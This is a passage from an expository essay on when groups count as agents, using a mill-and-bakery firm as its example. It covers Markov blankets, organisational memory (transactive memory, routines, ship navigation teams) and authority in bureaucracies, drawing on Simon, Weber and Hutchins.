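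This changes if the baker also reads about the harvest in the newspaper and starts saving flour. Then even an observer who has seen the delivery can predict the loaves better by knowing the harvest, so the analyst has to add the newspaper to the blanket.

### How the members' blankets combine

Active inference, the theory that Kulveit thought came closest to describing composite agents, divides a blanket into *sensory states*, through which the surroundings affect the inside, and *active states*, through which the inside affects the surroundings. The theory applies to systems that keep returning to a usual range of conditions. The inside of such a system behaves as if it held beliefs about the surroundings, and the system's actions tend to keep it in that range.

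In an introduction for engineers, *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents*, de Vries (2026) describes how several such agents can form a larger one. Each member starts with its own inside, blanket and surroundings. The analyst sorts each member's blanket and surroundings into a part that faces the other members and a part that faces the world beyond the group. The outward-facing blanket states of all the members together become the group's blanket. Everything that faces inward becomes part of the group's interior, along with the members' own insides. For the firm, the result looks like this:

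| Kind of state | At the mill | At the bakery | Place in the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The miller's plans | The baker's plans | Interior |
| Inward-facing sensory | Seeing how much flour is in the storeroom | Seeing how much flour is in the storeroom | Interior |
| Inward-facing active | Carrying sacks in | Taking sacks out | Interior |
| Surroundings between members | The storeroom | The storeroom | Interior |
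| Outward-facing sensory | Inspecting wheat | Taking customers' orders | Boundary |
| Outward-facing active | Ordering and paying for wheat | Handing over bread | Boundary |
| Surroundings beyond the group | The farmers | The customers | Surroundings |

The storeroom is outside both the miller and the baker, yet it is inside the firm.

De Vries gives three conditions under which the group counts as an agent of the same kind as its members. Under E1, members affect each other only through their blankets. For example, the miller decides to grind more and carries in extra sacks, and the baker sees the larger stock and plans more loaves. This condition secures the group's blanket, and it can fail in two ways. If neighbours can take flour from the storeroom, the surroundings affect the firm's interior without passing through anyone's senses, so the outward-facing states no longer separate the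 interior from the surroundings. If the miller and the baker could read each other's minds, the firm might keep its outer boundary, but they would lose the boundary between them and might no longer be two agents.

Under E2, each member's own thinking runs faster than the exchanges between members. The miller can do a dozen calculations between two trips to the storeroom, so an observer can average over those calculations and follow only slow quantities such as the stock of flour. If the mill and the bakery had to react to each other from second to second, the observer would have to track every individual. In Simon's building, changes are similarly fast within rooms and slow between them.

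E3 requires the group as a whole to have a steady state, meaning some conditions are likely, others are unlikely, and these probabilities stay the same over time. A firm that usually holds two weeks' flour and restocks when it runs low may have one. A firm that doubles in size every year does not, and neither does one that is closing down, because they have no usual range of conditions to return to. Both may still have very clear plans, so E3 leaves out some groups that most people would call agents.

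When all three conditions hold, the group's interior and actions tend to move towards states more probable in its steady state, as a single member's do. This satisfies Kulveit's requirement that a composite should be the same type of thing as its parts. But de Vries claims only that the group can be described this way, and notes that one can accept the equations without interpreting internal states as beliefs.

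Researchers have started to build such descriptions for particular groups. *Collective Sensing as Emergent Bayesian Inference* (2026) models a school of fish as one agent with a belief about the direction in which its surroundings get darker. The paper's hypothesis is that the school's collective movements carry out the inference. It also cites a result by Heins and colleagues for the Ising model, a standard physics model of many small magnets that influence their neighbours. They derived mathematically how a network of these magnets, each treated as an active inference agent, performs inference as a group.

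### Whether the blanket belongs to the world or to the model

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022) object that this literature confuses a feature of models with a feature of the world. They use "Pearl blanket" for a boundary in a statistical model and "Friston blanket", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston, for a real boundary in the world. They argue that the mathematics of Pearl blankets doesn't show that Friston blankets exist.

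Their main example is a simulation that Friston published in 2013, in which particles move in a "primordial soup" and a blanket seems to form around some of them. To find the blanket, Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside. He counted only electrochemical forces as connections, although the simulation also contained Newtonian ones. A different number of particles or a different threshold for a connection could have put the blanket elsewhere. An analyst of the firm faces similar choices, since counting messages may give a different boundary from counting payments.

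Blankets can also put an agent's boundary in odd places. Pearl defines a variable's blanket as its direct causes, its direct effects, and any other direct causes of those effects. Suppose a doctor taps a patient's knee. The hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the spinal nerve cells that make the leg kick. Because they share this effect, the hammer belongs to the blanket around the brain's command, which makes it part of the patient's boundary. Adding the tendon and the muscle to the model would avoid this, but then the blanket depends on how much detail the analyst includes.

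Bruineberg and colleagues accept Markov blankets as a tool. They argue that anyone who wants to use them to find real boundaries must first justify choosing one model over another, and that this justification may by itself determine where the boundaries are.

Some replies accept part of this. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) agree that it is dangerous to draw conclusions about the world from a modelling tool, but they see a continuum between the two readings where Bruineberg and colleagues see a sharp division. Another commentary, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", but the beholder can be the agent itself. To learn from its actions, an agent has to work out which later events they caused, and to do that it has to represent its own boundary.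 A firm whose sales fall, for example, needs to know whether the cause was its own price increase or a rival's price cut.

A more technical reply is to detect Markov blankets from data. In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) concede that the definition alone is too broad, because every microscopic element has a blanket at every moment. They therefore apply Occam's razor and prefer the division that gives the simplest account of how the whole system behaves. Their algorithm labels each small element at each moment as part of the inside, the boundary or the environment. An element's label can change over time, but not directly from inside to environment. This allows an object to persist while its material changes, as a flame does, or a firm when its staff change.

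The simulations used to test the algorithm included Newton's cradle, the desk toy with five hanging balls. Most often, the algorithm labelled the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. In the next most common result, the still balls were the boundary between the object on one side and the environment on the other. For a burning fuse, the algorithm sometimes labelled the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object, but it scored such results lower.

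This makes boundaries less arbitrary, because some divisions fit the data worse than others. The boundaries still aren't unique, as the cradle shows, and the analyst still decides what to measure. Beck and Ramstead also tested physical and artificial-life simulations, where recording every element is much easier than in an organisation.

### Individuals as carriers of information

In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, David Krakauer and colleagues (2020) define an individual as a collection of parts that carries information from its past into its future. This lets them look for individuals without first finding a physical boundary. If *S<sub>t</sub>* is the state of a possible individual today, their measure for organisms is the mutual information *I(S<sub>t</sub>; S<sub>t+1</sub>)*, the number of bits that today's state gives about tomorrow's. Their measure for colonies, *I(S<sub>t</sub>;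 S<sub>t+1</sub> | E<sub>t</sub>)*, counts only the information that today's state adds for an observer who already knows *E<sub>t</sub>*, the state of the surroundings. They also describe a driven form of individuality, which depends more heavily on the environment.

A market stall opens on dry days and closes on wet ones. If wet and dry days are equally common and the weather stays the same from one day to the next nine times in ten, knowing whether the stall is open today gives about 0.53 bits of information about whether it will open tomorrow. But someone who already knows today's weather learns nothing more from the stall, so its score on the colony measure is zero. A bakery that works from an order book scores above zero on both measures, because last week's orders affect tomorrow's baking whatever the weather.

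An analyst can add or remove parts and see how the scores change, so even a group scattered over several towns may count as an individual to some degree. The analyst still has to choose the variables and the length of a time step, so the objection that Bruineberg and colleagues raised against blankets may also apply here. A high score also doesn't imply agency. A locked archive does nothing, but it would score high because its contents will be the same tomorrow as they are today.

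### Shared staff, contractors and merged programs

A person can easily belong to two larger wholes, unlike a cell in the body. Cat keeps the mill's accounts by day and serves as treasurer of the town's traders' guild in the evening, so a division that assigns each person to only one group can't place her properly. *Complex systems* (2011), a blog post on Simon's ideas, makes a similar point about labour unions and business lobbies, which influence the state without being part of it and are active in other systems too.

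Markov blankets help here because they separate variables and need not separate people. Cat's entries in the order book belong to the firm's interior, and the payments she makes for the guild belong to the guild's. But her memory complicates this separation. If she learns at work that the firm is short of money and then argues in the guild for lower fees, the firm's interior has affected the guild outside any official channel, so the analyst has to count Cat herself as a channel between them. If most of the guild's officers also worked for the firm, the boundary between the two might separate very little.

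Whether a contractor falls inside the boundary depends largely on the period over which messages are counted. During the refit, the carpenter may exchange forty messages a week with Dan, ten times as many as Ann does, so a count from that month alone would put him in the bakery, while a count for the whole year would put him outside. His other customers also matter, because a delay at someone else's house can keep him away from the shop.

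A carpenter who has worked only for one firm for five years, and who takes instructions from its manager every morning, is part of the firm for the purpose of predicting what it will do, whatever his contract calls him. American judges similarly looked past separate incorporation when they counted actors in antitrust cases. An insurer deciding who pays for the carpenter's injuries might still need a different boundary. *Environment-Centric Active Inference* (2024) takes the same view of organisms, arguing that a living thing has more than one Markov blanket and that the choice among them depends on the goal.

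Software can change its boundaries much faster. Suppose one program takes bread orders, another buys flour, and they coordinate by sending messages. The day before a holiday, orders arrive so fast that the messages pile up, so the operator merges them into one program with a common memory. After the rush, the operator splits the program in two again.

Heavy load can also make agents split. *Organization Self-Design of Distributed Production Systems* (1992), by Toru Ishida, Les Gasser and Makoto Yokoo, describes rule-based programs that split so that more of them can work in parallel, and combine when the load falls, which frees hardware. Splitting helps when computation causes the delay, but if messages cause it, merging helps instead.

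Before the rush, each program has its own blanket, which includes the messages it exchanges with the other. In the merged program those messages disappear and the two interiors affect each other directly, somewhat like cells that share signals. After the split there are two blankets again. Customers may not notice, because the outer boundary stays the same while the number of agents inside goes from two to one and back. If the operator merged and split the programs every few minutes, an observer might do better to treat them throughout as one system that sometimes runs in two parts. Boundaries also don't determine whether the flour buyer is the same agent after the rush as before it. That depends partly on which records each program keeps when they separate.

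### Why a boundary is not enough

An observer needs some boundary to treat a group as an agent. An observer who predicts that the firm will buy extra wheat for the June weddings assumes that the firm knows about the orders. The observer therefore has to distinguish what has reached the firm from what has only happened in the town.

But boundaries are far more common than agents. Bruineberg and colleagues point out that researchers have applied the mathematics of active inference to the Earth's climate and to the Watt governor, a device that keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. The same mathematics may apply equally well to trading partners. Before the merger, the miller and the baker affected each other only through flour and prices, thought faster than they traded, and had settled into a yearly routine. If an analyst draws a boundary around the two, E1 to E3 hold about as well as they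 do for the firm.

Beck and Ramstead count two objects as the same type if their boundaries behave the same way over time, whatever happens inside. In ordinary years, the firm and the trading partners might buy the same wheat and sell the same bread, which would make them the same type by this definition. They would differ when both halves had to change their plans together, such as when a new oven needs a different flour, because the manager can order the change while the traders have to bargain over it. A boundary is therefore necessary for a composite agent but not sufficient, since the firm's advantage in such a year comes from what is inside the boundary.

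## Memory that outlasts the members

The manager can't have new millstones ready the week the new oven arrives without knowing what the firm has already promised, such as bread for two weddings and payment to a farmer by the end of the month. The firm may have made some of these promises before the manager joined. If it still keeps them, it must have some memory besides the manager's.

### Replacing the members one at a time

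An observer can look for such a memory with a *replacement test*, which involves replacing the members one at a time until no original member is left, then checking whether the group's behaviour still depends on what happened to it before.

Suppose two bakeries are alike except that, six years ago, an innkeeper cheated one of them out of the price of two hundred loaves. Its clerk wrote "cash only" beside the innkeeper's name. Everyone at both bakeries has since left, and newcomers have replaced them. When the innkeeper orders again, the bakery he cheated asks for cash and the other gives credit. The fraud explains the difference, even though nobody at either bakery remembers it.

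The second bakery is a comparison, because a group may keep its old behaviour only because its surroundings haven't changed. Both bakeries open at six, as they did six years ago, but so would any bakery in a town where people start work at seven. Cohen (2012), in *Perceiving and Remembering Routine Action*, credits Simon with a similar point. If people in organisations simply chose the best action for their circumstances, their behaviour would change as soon as the circumstances did, and nobody would complain that routines resist change.

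In 1961, the psychologists Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell ran a version of this test. They asked small groups in a dark room to estimate how far a point of light moved. The light was still, but in darkness it seems to drift, and people usually report a few inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted confederates who reported more than a foot, then replaced the members one by one. The inflated estimates lasted for several generations after the last confederate had left, though they gradually shrank and eventually returned to normal. A group's past can therefore influence people who never met anyone involved in it, even if nobody writes anything down, though the influence may then fade.

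The speed of replacement also matters. If people leave one at a time, newcomers can learn from those who remain, but if everyone leaves at once, the newcomers have only the papers and the equipment.

| Where the firm keeps its past | Example | One person leaves | Everyone leaves at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written records | "Cash only" in the order book | The entry stays | The entry stays, but the newcomers must know where to look |
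| Routines | The mill grinds rye first because the dark loaves bake longest | Colleagues' actions show the newcomer what to do | The routine disappears, apart from what the tools and the layout suggest |
| Knowledge of who knows what | Everyone asks Eve about the oven | If Eve leaves, nobody knows whom to ask | The knowledge disappears |

Written records survive best, and Max Weber counted files among the defining features of a bureaucracy. Teams of AI programs can use shared files similarly. But a record may preserve a conclusion without the reason for it. If the clerk wrote just "cash only", the bakery may keep demanding cash long after an honest family has bought the inn. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe organisations as learning by turning inferences from their history into routines that guide behaviour, and those inferences can remain in use after everyone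 has forgotten the history.

### Knowing whom to ask

Nobody in the firm needs to know everything if people know whom to ask. The psychologist Daniel Wegner called this *transactive memory*. It consists of the members' own memories and the communication through which they store and find information for one another.

Wegner compared such a group to a network of computers and identified three processes that both need. *Directory updating* means learning who knows what, as when Dan finds out that Eve once repaired the oven. *Information allocation* means passing new information to the right person, as when a letter about chimneys arrives and Dan gives it to Eve. *Retrieval coordination* means planning how to find information, as when the oven starts to smoke and Dan asks Eve before anyone at the mill.

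In *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*, Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) tested whether learning together builds this kind of memory. They taught people to assemble transistor radios, either alone or in groups of three. A week later, everyone worked in same-gender groups of three to recall the procedure and assemble a radio. People who had trained in a group returned to that group, while those who had trained alone joined new groups.

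The groups that had trained together recalled more of the procedure and built better radios. The researchers also used videotapes to rate how far members specialised in remembering different steps, how smoothly they worked together and how much they trusted one another's knowledge. Liang and colleagues concluded that joint training had helped mainly by developing transactive memory.

The members of these groups had also had more time to get to know each other, which might have helped by itself. In a 1996 follow-up, Richard Moreland, Linda Argote and Ramayya Krishnan gave some people who had trained alone a team-building exercise, and had others train in one group and then build the radio in another. Neither did as well as groups that trained and stayed together. The people who changed groups had practised assembling radios with others, but what they had learned about their first partners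 was no use with new ones.

Lewis and Herndon (2011) report that later laboratory and field research has consistently found better performance in groups with stronger transactive memory. Such groups may still not use everything their members know. If three people each independently remember half of the steps, perfect pooling would recover 1 − (½)³, or 87.5 per cent. A group that recalled 70 per cent would do better than any of its members on average, but would still lose a fifth of what they knew between them. Psychologists often find such losses when people try to remember a list together.

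Transactive memory is also the store most vulnerable to staff turnover, because it is about particular people. A firm can reduce the problem by attaching knowledge to roles. If everyone knows to ask whoever runs the oven, and each person who runs it trains a successor, Eve can retire without leaving a gap.

### Routines that no one person holds

In *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982), Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter argued that a firm remembers how to do things largely by doing them. The firm may have no written rule about grinding rye first, but Ann starts on the rye because Bob has brought up the rye sacks, and the baker heats the oven slowly because the first delivery is dark flour.

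Feldman and Rafaeli (2002) note that Nelson and Winter described routines as an organisation's skills, as truces among its members and as its genetic material. A rota for sweeping the storeroom is like a truce if the miller's and baker's people once quarrelled over the job and now follow the rota to avoid another quarrel. The firm's routines are like genetic material if it opens a second bakery and runs it the same way as the first.

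Michael Cohen and Paul Bacdayan found a way to watch a routine form, using a two-person card game described in *Organizational Routines Are Stored as Procedural Memory* (1994). Egidi sets out the rules in *Routines, Hierarchies of Problems, Procedural Behaviour* (1994) and repeats the experiment with 32 pairs playing 40 games each.

The game uses six cards: the two, three and four of a red suit and of a black suit. Two players hold one card each. Two of the other cards lie face down, one lies face up and one lies on a spot called the target. The pair has to get the red two onto the target, and earns more by finishing games faster. On each turn, a player swaps the card in hand for one on the table or passes. One player, the Colourkeeper, may swap with the target only if the colour there stays the same, and the other, the Numberkeeper, only if the number does. The players can't talk or see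 each other's cards.

Suppose the target is the black three and the face-up card is the black two. The Colourkeeper holds the red two but can't play it on a black card. The Numberkeeper holds the black four. The pair can win in four moves:

| Turn | Move | Card on the target afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Colourkeeper | Swaps the red two for the face-up black two | Black three |
| Numberkeeper | Swaps the black four for the face-up red two | Black three |
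| Colourkeeper | Swaps the black two for the black three on the target | Black two |
| Numberkeeper | Swaps the red two for the black two on the target | Red two |

A Numberkeeper who has played many such games may pick up a face-up red two at once, without working out what comes next. Egidi argues that there are too many possible sequences for players to memorise, so they learn a few rules of the form "if this, then that", about the cards or about the partner's last move. The winning sequence came from two sets of rules that fitted together, although neither player had all the knowledge a supervisor would need to plan the best play.

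Cohen and Bacdayan argued that players store their parts of the routine in *procedural memory*, the memory for how to do things such as riding a bicycle. It works fast, fades slowly and is hard to put into words. In Cohen's later summary of this and similar experiments, the pairs' routines had the same properties. Practised players got their next card ready while waiting for the move they expected from their partner. When the task changed, they sometimes used a familiar sequence that no longer suited the cards.

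Cohen's favourite example of such a mistake comes from the Cuban missile crisis. A shipload of Soviet soldiers landed at Havana in civilian clothes, as ordered, to avoid detection. They then formed neat ranks on the dock and marched away.

Mistakes of this kind are good evidence of memory, because present circumstances don't explain them. In a later tournament with the same game, two groups of pairs practised on different sets of deals, each favouring a different strategy. When both groups played the same deals, they tended to stick to the strategy they had practised, even where the other one would have been quicker.

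Some groups adjust to change better than others. In *Dynamic Capabilities and Their Characteristic Qualities*, Wollersheim and Heimeriks had 168 people play an extended version of the game and made the partners change roles without warning. Groups with a greater "dynamic capability", meaning a learned way of modifying their own routines, chose more suitable sequences after the change and acted with more deliberation. A group's memory can thus include ways of revising what it has learned.

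If a practised Numberkeeper left, half of the routine would go too. The Colourkeeper would still put the red two where a partner could take it, so a newcomer might soon learn the other half. Evidence from shops suggests that firms can make it easier for newcomers to take over. Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman (2008) analysed four years of staff turnover at the stores of an American retail chain. On average, higher turnover went with lower profit margins and worse customer service, but they found no such effect at stores that followed standard procedures closely. Those stores may also have had better managers, which could explain part of the difference.

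### Finding a ship's position

The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins sailed with United States Navy ships in the 1980s to study how people think at work. In the book that followed, *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), he treats a ship's navigation team as a single cognitive and computational system.

One person usually navigates a ship in open water, but near a harbour there is too much to do in too little time, so a team of up to ten takes over. Keller and Bazerman (1996), in *Review Symposium*, summarise how the team on one helicopter carrier worked out its position, usually every three minutes. Two sailors stood outside with telescopic sights, one on each side of the ship. At a signal over the intercom, they took the bearings of three landmarks the team had already chosen. A bearing is the direction from the ship to a landmark, in degrees clockwise from north, so 090 is due east. They reported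 the bearings over the intercom to a recorder on the bridge, who wrote them in a log and repeated them aloud. The plotter then used a tool like a protractor to draw a pencil line on the chart for each bearing.

The ship must lie somewhere on each line, so two lines give a position and the third checks it. Suppose a lighthouse is two miles due east of the ship, a church is two miles due north, and a water tower is two miles east and two miles north. The correct bearings are 090, 000 and 045, and the three lines meet at a point. If a sailor reports 054 for the tower instead of 045, the lines form a triangle with sides of about 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 miles. With only the church and the tower, the lines would still cross, but about half a mile north of the ship, and the plotter would have no warning of the error. Hutchins remarks in *Imagining the Cognitive Life of Things* that a navigator's anxiety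 generally grows in proportion to the size of the triangle.

*Career Trajectory Through Different Roles* points out that each new reading replaces the last one on the instruments, but the plotted position stays on the chart. The navigators use the marks on the chart to estimate where the ship will be three minutes later, and they choose three landmarks whose lines will cross at steep angles there. The sailors outside then look at one of those landmarks, such as a church, because of a mark that somebody else made on a chart they can't see.

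The plotter does only the last step of computing the position, with numbers that come from other people. To the sailors outside, a bearing may be only three digits on a scale. Senior members understand the whole procedure, but nobody follows all of it as it happens. In *Learning to navigate* (1993), Hutchins describes such results as joint accomplishments that belong to no individual.

In *Learning from Error*, Seifert and Hutchins explain how navy teams cope with frequent crew changes. Newcomers begin with the simplest jobs, such as taking bearings, and move on to recording and plotting as they gain experience. People therefore tend to receive information from someone whose job they used to do. When a bearing looks wrong, the plotter can often guess what went wrong outside. Others hear the correction and learn from it too.

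Seifert and Hutchins found surprisingly high rates of error, but team members caught and corrected nearly all of the errors before they affected the final result. However, the team has to make time for teaching during the work, and when everyone is busy, the feedback may be no more than a complaint. Seifert and Hutchins closely observed several ships but didn't compare crews that changed often with crews that stayed together, so the study explains how a team can survive turnover but doesn't measure how much turnover harms its performance.

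### Whether records can be part of a mind

Philosophers disagree about whether a chart or an order book can literally be part of anyone's memory. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in the notebook, while Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what Inga's memory does for her, and is therefore part of his mind. By the same reasoning, a chart might be part of the navigation team's mind.

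Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa objected that something can affect a person's thinking without being part of it. Spectacles help a person read, but only the person understands the words. Adams and Aizawa also held that marks on paper have meaning only because people have agreed on how to read them, while thoughts don't depend on agreement. On their view, the chart supplies information to the sailors, who do all the thinking in their own heads.

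The same dispute arises about groups. Georg Theiner and colleagues claimed in 2010 that some mental capacities usually ascribed to individuals apply equally well to groups, and *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* takes up that claim. *Transactive Memory Systems* (2013) treats transactive memory as a group memory that emerges from how members store and retrieve information together. In *Transactive Memory Reconstructed*, Huebner more cautiously offers only a limited defence of Wegner's idea.

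A composite agent can have a memory even if Adams and Aizawa are right about minds, because the definition of an agent used here depends on how the whole behaves. The ship turns at a certain buoy because someone drew a line on the chart an hour ago, before the watch changed. To predict the turn, an observer needs to know about the line but not which sailor will read it. Hutchins's *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds* describes something similar in airliners. Before landing, the pilots look up the right speeds and set markers around the rim of the speed dial. They then compare the needle with the markers instead of recalling the numbers, so the cockpit's memory for speeds can be much better than their own.

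The objection does rule out some records. A chart locked in a drawer doesn't affect where the ship goes, and an order book that nobody opens doesn't affect how much bread is baked. Records are part of a group's memory only if members regularly consult them and act on what they read.

### Whether prices are a market's memory

Prices can also outlast the people who set them. If newcomers gradually took over every stall in the valley, they would probably start from last week's flour price, which reflects last summer's poor harvest. So a market seems at first to pass the replacement test.

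But a price contains much less information than a record does. Friedrich Hayek saw this as an advantage. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he pointed out that when tin becomes scarce, its users need to know only that they should use less of it, not whether a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for tin. The firm's manager, however, often needs the reason. If flour is expensive because of a poor harvest, it will probably stay expensive until next summer, but if a bridge is down, it may be cheap again in two weeks. A manager can't tell these cases apart from the price alone, but can plan for either with notes on earlier shortages.

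Market prices may also fail the comparison that the two bakeries passed. Two valleys could have different histories but the same stocks, tastes, property and expectations today. In the standard model of a competitive market, flour costs the same in both if only one set of prices balances supply and demand. The past affects the price only through what people now own, want and expect, so an observer who already knew these things would learn little more from yesterday's price. Real traders do study old prices, but each does so for their own purposes.

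The firm can also remember what it has promised. If a baker at the firm accepts a wedding order and then retires, the next baker can look up the order in the order book, and the couple still get their bread. If an independent baker retires after accepting the order, the market price of bread doesn't record it, and the couple have to find another baker unless someone has bought the business and agreed to honour its promises.

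## Control over the members: departments and bureaucracies

The firm keeps its promises only if its members carry out decisions that others made. If the order book shows that the retired baker promised sixty loaves for a Saturday wedding, the new baker has to get up at three in the morning to make them, though she had no say in the order and may think the price too low.

### Accepting someone else's decision

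In an organisation, people mostly do this because they accept authority. *The Proverbs of Administration* (Simon, 1946) defines a subordinate's acceptance of authority as letting another person's decision guide what he does, whatever he thinks of its merits. For example, if an officer chooses a hose over an extinguisher, the fireman uses the hose even if he would have preferred the extinguisher.

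The fireman treats the officer's decision as a *premise* of his own choices, meaning a starting point that he doesn't reconsider. A member can accept authority in this way and remain an agent, because he still has to work out what to do. *Herbert A. Simon* (Simonsen 1994), a set of lecture notes on Simon's book *Administrative Behavior*, repeats the example of a park foreman who decides each day whether to cut grass, plant or mend roads. Other people have already settled the budget and how tidy the park should be. The baker who is told "sixty loaves by nine on Saturday" likewise still decides when to light the oven.

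As Coase noted, an employee agrees to obey only within limits. In his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations* (1978), Simon calls the range within these limits a "zone of indifference or acceptance". He had earlier modeled when people should prefer employment to a contract for a specified service, and how far the employer's authority should then extend, in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951).

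Suppose the baker hires the helper for a winter in which it snows one morning in four. Kneading is worth 8 coins to the baker on a clear morning and 4 on a snowy one, when fewer customers come. Clearing the path is worth 10 coins on a snowy morning and nothing on a clear one. The helper values the effort of kneading at 2 coins and the effort of clearing snow at 3. A contract for kneading alone produces an average gain of 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 4 − 2 = 5 coins a morning, which the two can divide through the wage. If the baker may choose the task each morning, the average gain is 0.75 × (8 − 2) + 0.25 × (10 − 3) = 6.25 coins.

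Now suppose mending the icy roof is worth 11 coins to the baker on a snowy morning but costs the helper 12 in effort and danger. If the contract allowed it, a selfish baker would order the roof mended whenever it snowed, and the average gain would fall to 4.25 coins, less than under the contract for kneading. Both do better if the helper may refuse to go on the roof.

Authority also varies by subject. Luther Gulick, a leading writer on administration in the 1930s, held that nobody should take orders from more than one superior. Simon replied that no organisation had ever worked like that. An officer who follows the accounting department's rules for ordering supplies is under the accountants' authority in that matter, even if his own chief directs everything else. Simon found it easier to defend a weaker rule, that when two commands conflict, the subordinate should have one definite person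 he must obey.

Even the weaker rule has a drawback. If a city's police chief always prevails when he and the training officer disagree about how to train police, the city makes little use of what the training officer knows.

### Offices, rules, files and hierarchy

If the helper obeys the baker only because he likes her, her authority ends when she leaves. *Economy and Society*, by the German sociologist Max Weber, was published after his death in 1920 and describes bureaucracy, an arrangement that avoids this problem. In a bureaucracy, each office has fixed duties and powers, and higher offices supervise lower ones. Officials follow general rules that newcomers can learn, and they keep written files. They are trained for the work and receive a salary, but they own neither their posts nor the equipment they use.

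Of these features, the office does the most to make the body independent of particular officials, because it gives a successor the same powers over the same people from the first day. The successor can then learn from the files what the previous holder promised, and everyone else knows from the rules what to expect. Files are not enough on their own, since a shopkeeper may leave excellent files that nobody has the right to act on. Hierarchy helps only if it connects offices, so that the miller obeys whoever is manager. A gang has a hierarchy, but it may fall apart when its leader dies, because the members obeyed him personally.

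Weber noted that a bureaucracy can survive a conquest. An occupying army needs to replace only the top officials, and the rest go on collecting taxes and issuing permits. The same control structure then serves different aims, so control and common aims are separate conditions for a composite agent.

### Steering with a weak top

Weber also thought that a minister is often an amateur among experts, who know the files and can choose which ones the minister sees. A ministry with a weak minister may still have control, if control means that the ministry as a whole can steer.

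*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that would not come about anyway, and to achieve them reliably. To achieve a goal, a person or group has to observe the surroundings, decide what to do and act, and repeat this until it succeeds. It also needs enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and parts whose own goals fit the larger one well enough. It doesn't need a single all-powerful hierarchy. Chin and colleagues give the example of Nicolas Bourbaki, a name under which a group of mathematicians began publishing in the 1930s. They set out to rewrite modern mathematics in a rigorous and abstract form, and met regularly to criticise every draft together.

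Suppose the firm's manager is timid and signs whatever the staff bring her. If Ann grinds wheat whenever fewer than ten sacks of flour remain, and Dan fills orders by date, the firm will still deliver its bread and recover from a late delivery of wheat. It will do worse when the new oven needs a different flour, because no rule covers that and nobody will settle the argument about which flour to use.

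Even a strong leader may have less influence than procedures that nobody has thought about for years. The political scientist Graham Allison's *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969) gives an example. In October 1962, after American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted a "surgical" air strike that would hit only the missiles. The military instead offered a plan for about 500 sorties, which would also bomb airfields and other targets. American manuals classified the missiles as "mobile", so the planners assumed they needed to bomb widely.

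According to Allison, nobody examined the narrow strike carefully during the first week, when Kennedy decided on a naval blockade. A closer look in the second week revealed that moving and reassembling the missiles would take six days. The planners reclassified them from "mobile" to "movable" and drew up a narrow strike, which became a real option. An entry in a manual had influenced the plan the president received more than his own wishes had.

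Stephen Krasner objected in 1972 that accounts like Allison's excuse presidents too easily, since a president appoints the heads of agencies and can look into any matter he thinks important. Kennedy could have asked on the first day how long it took to move a missile, but he would first have had to suspect that the word "mobile" was the problem. Krasner is right that leaders can override procedures, but only a few at a time, and members go on following the rest.

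### Departments with aims of their own

As a student in the 1930s, Simon studied Milwaukee's public playgrounds, which the school board and the city's public works department ran together. The heads of the two agencies argued constantly about how much to spend on maintenance and how much on supervising play, though they seemed to agree on what the programme was for and neither appeared to be trying to take over the other's work. Simon recalls that the public works administrator saw a playground as a green space in a crowded city, while the recreation administrator saw it as a place where children could play together with adults to guide them.

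Economics textbooks advised them to compare what an extra dollar would achieve in each use, but they couldn't measure this. Simon concluded that when people can't connect an organisation's goal to particular actions, they judge their decisions by a smaller goal that they can connect to those actions. He called this *subgoal identification*. It doesn't require selfishness, though he thought self-interest could influence which smaller goal people choose.

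Each office was therefore an agent within a larger one, like the bakery department in the merged firm. Someone who treated Milwaukee as a single agent could predict that it would open playgrounds in summer, but not that one office would ask for fences and another for play leaders. Chin and colleagues similarly describe departments, teams and individual employees as "sub-entities" that set their own goals within an organisation.

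In a 1958 study, DeWitt Dearborn and Simon tested whether executives see problems in terms of their own departments. They gave 23 middle managers a long business case about a steel company and asked which problem its new president should deal with first. The chapter *I'll See It When I Believe It* reports that 83 per cent of the sales executives named sales, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The original counts show that both groups were small.

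| Department | Managers | Named sales | Named unclear organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Production | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Accounting | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 | 3 |

Ten of the 23 managers named sales. If departments made no difference, the chance that five or more of the six sales executives would be among those ten is about 3.5 per cent. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but one or two different answers would have weakened it considerably.

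Three of the four accountants named sales, as Simon also mentions in his lecture. Their jobs involved analysing which products made money, so their answers may still reflect their experience. Textbooks have oversimplified this result. OpenStax's *Barriers to Accurate Social Perception* wrongly states that everyone, including the accountants, considered their own specialty the most important.

Later studies cast doubt on the general claim. In his replication, *Selectivity and Selective Perception*, James Walsh used managers' whole work histories and several measures of how they handled information, and did not find the managers narrow-minded. In *Functional background as a determinant of executives' selective perception*, a field study of top executives, Waller, Huber and Glick (1995) found that the area the executives had worked in did not affect which changes they perceived in their organisations'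 surroundings.

Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (1997), in *The selective perception of managers revisited*, repeated Dearborn and Simon's study as well as Walsh's, and attributed the studies' conflicting results largely to differences in procedure. Managers perceived a broader range of problems when researchers encouraged them to name more. Asking for the single most urgent problem, as Dearborn and Simon did, may therefore reveal what a manager thinks of first without showing what else the manager can see.

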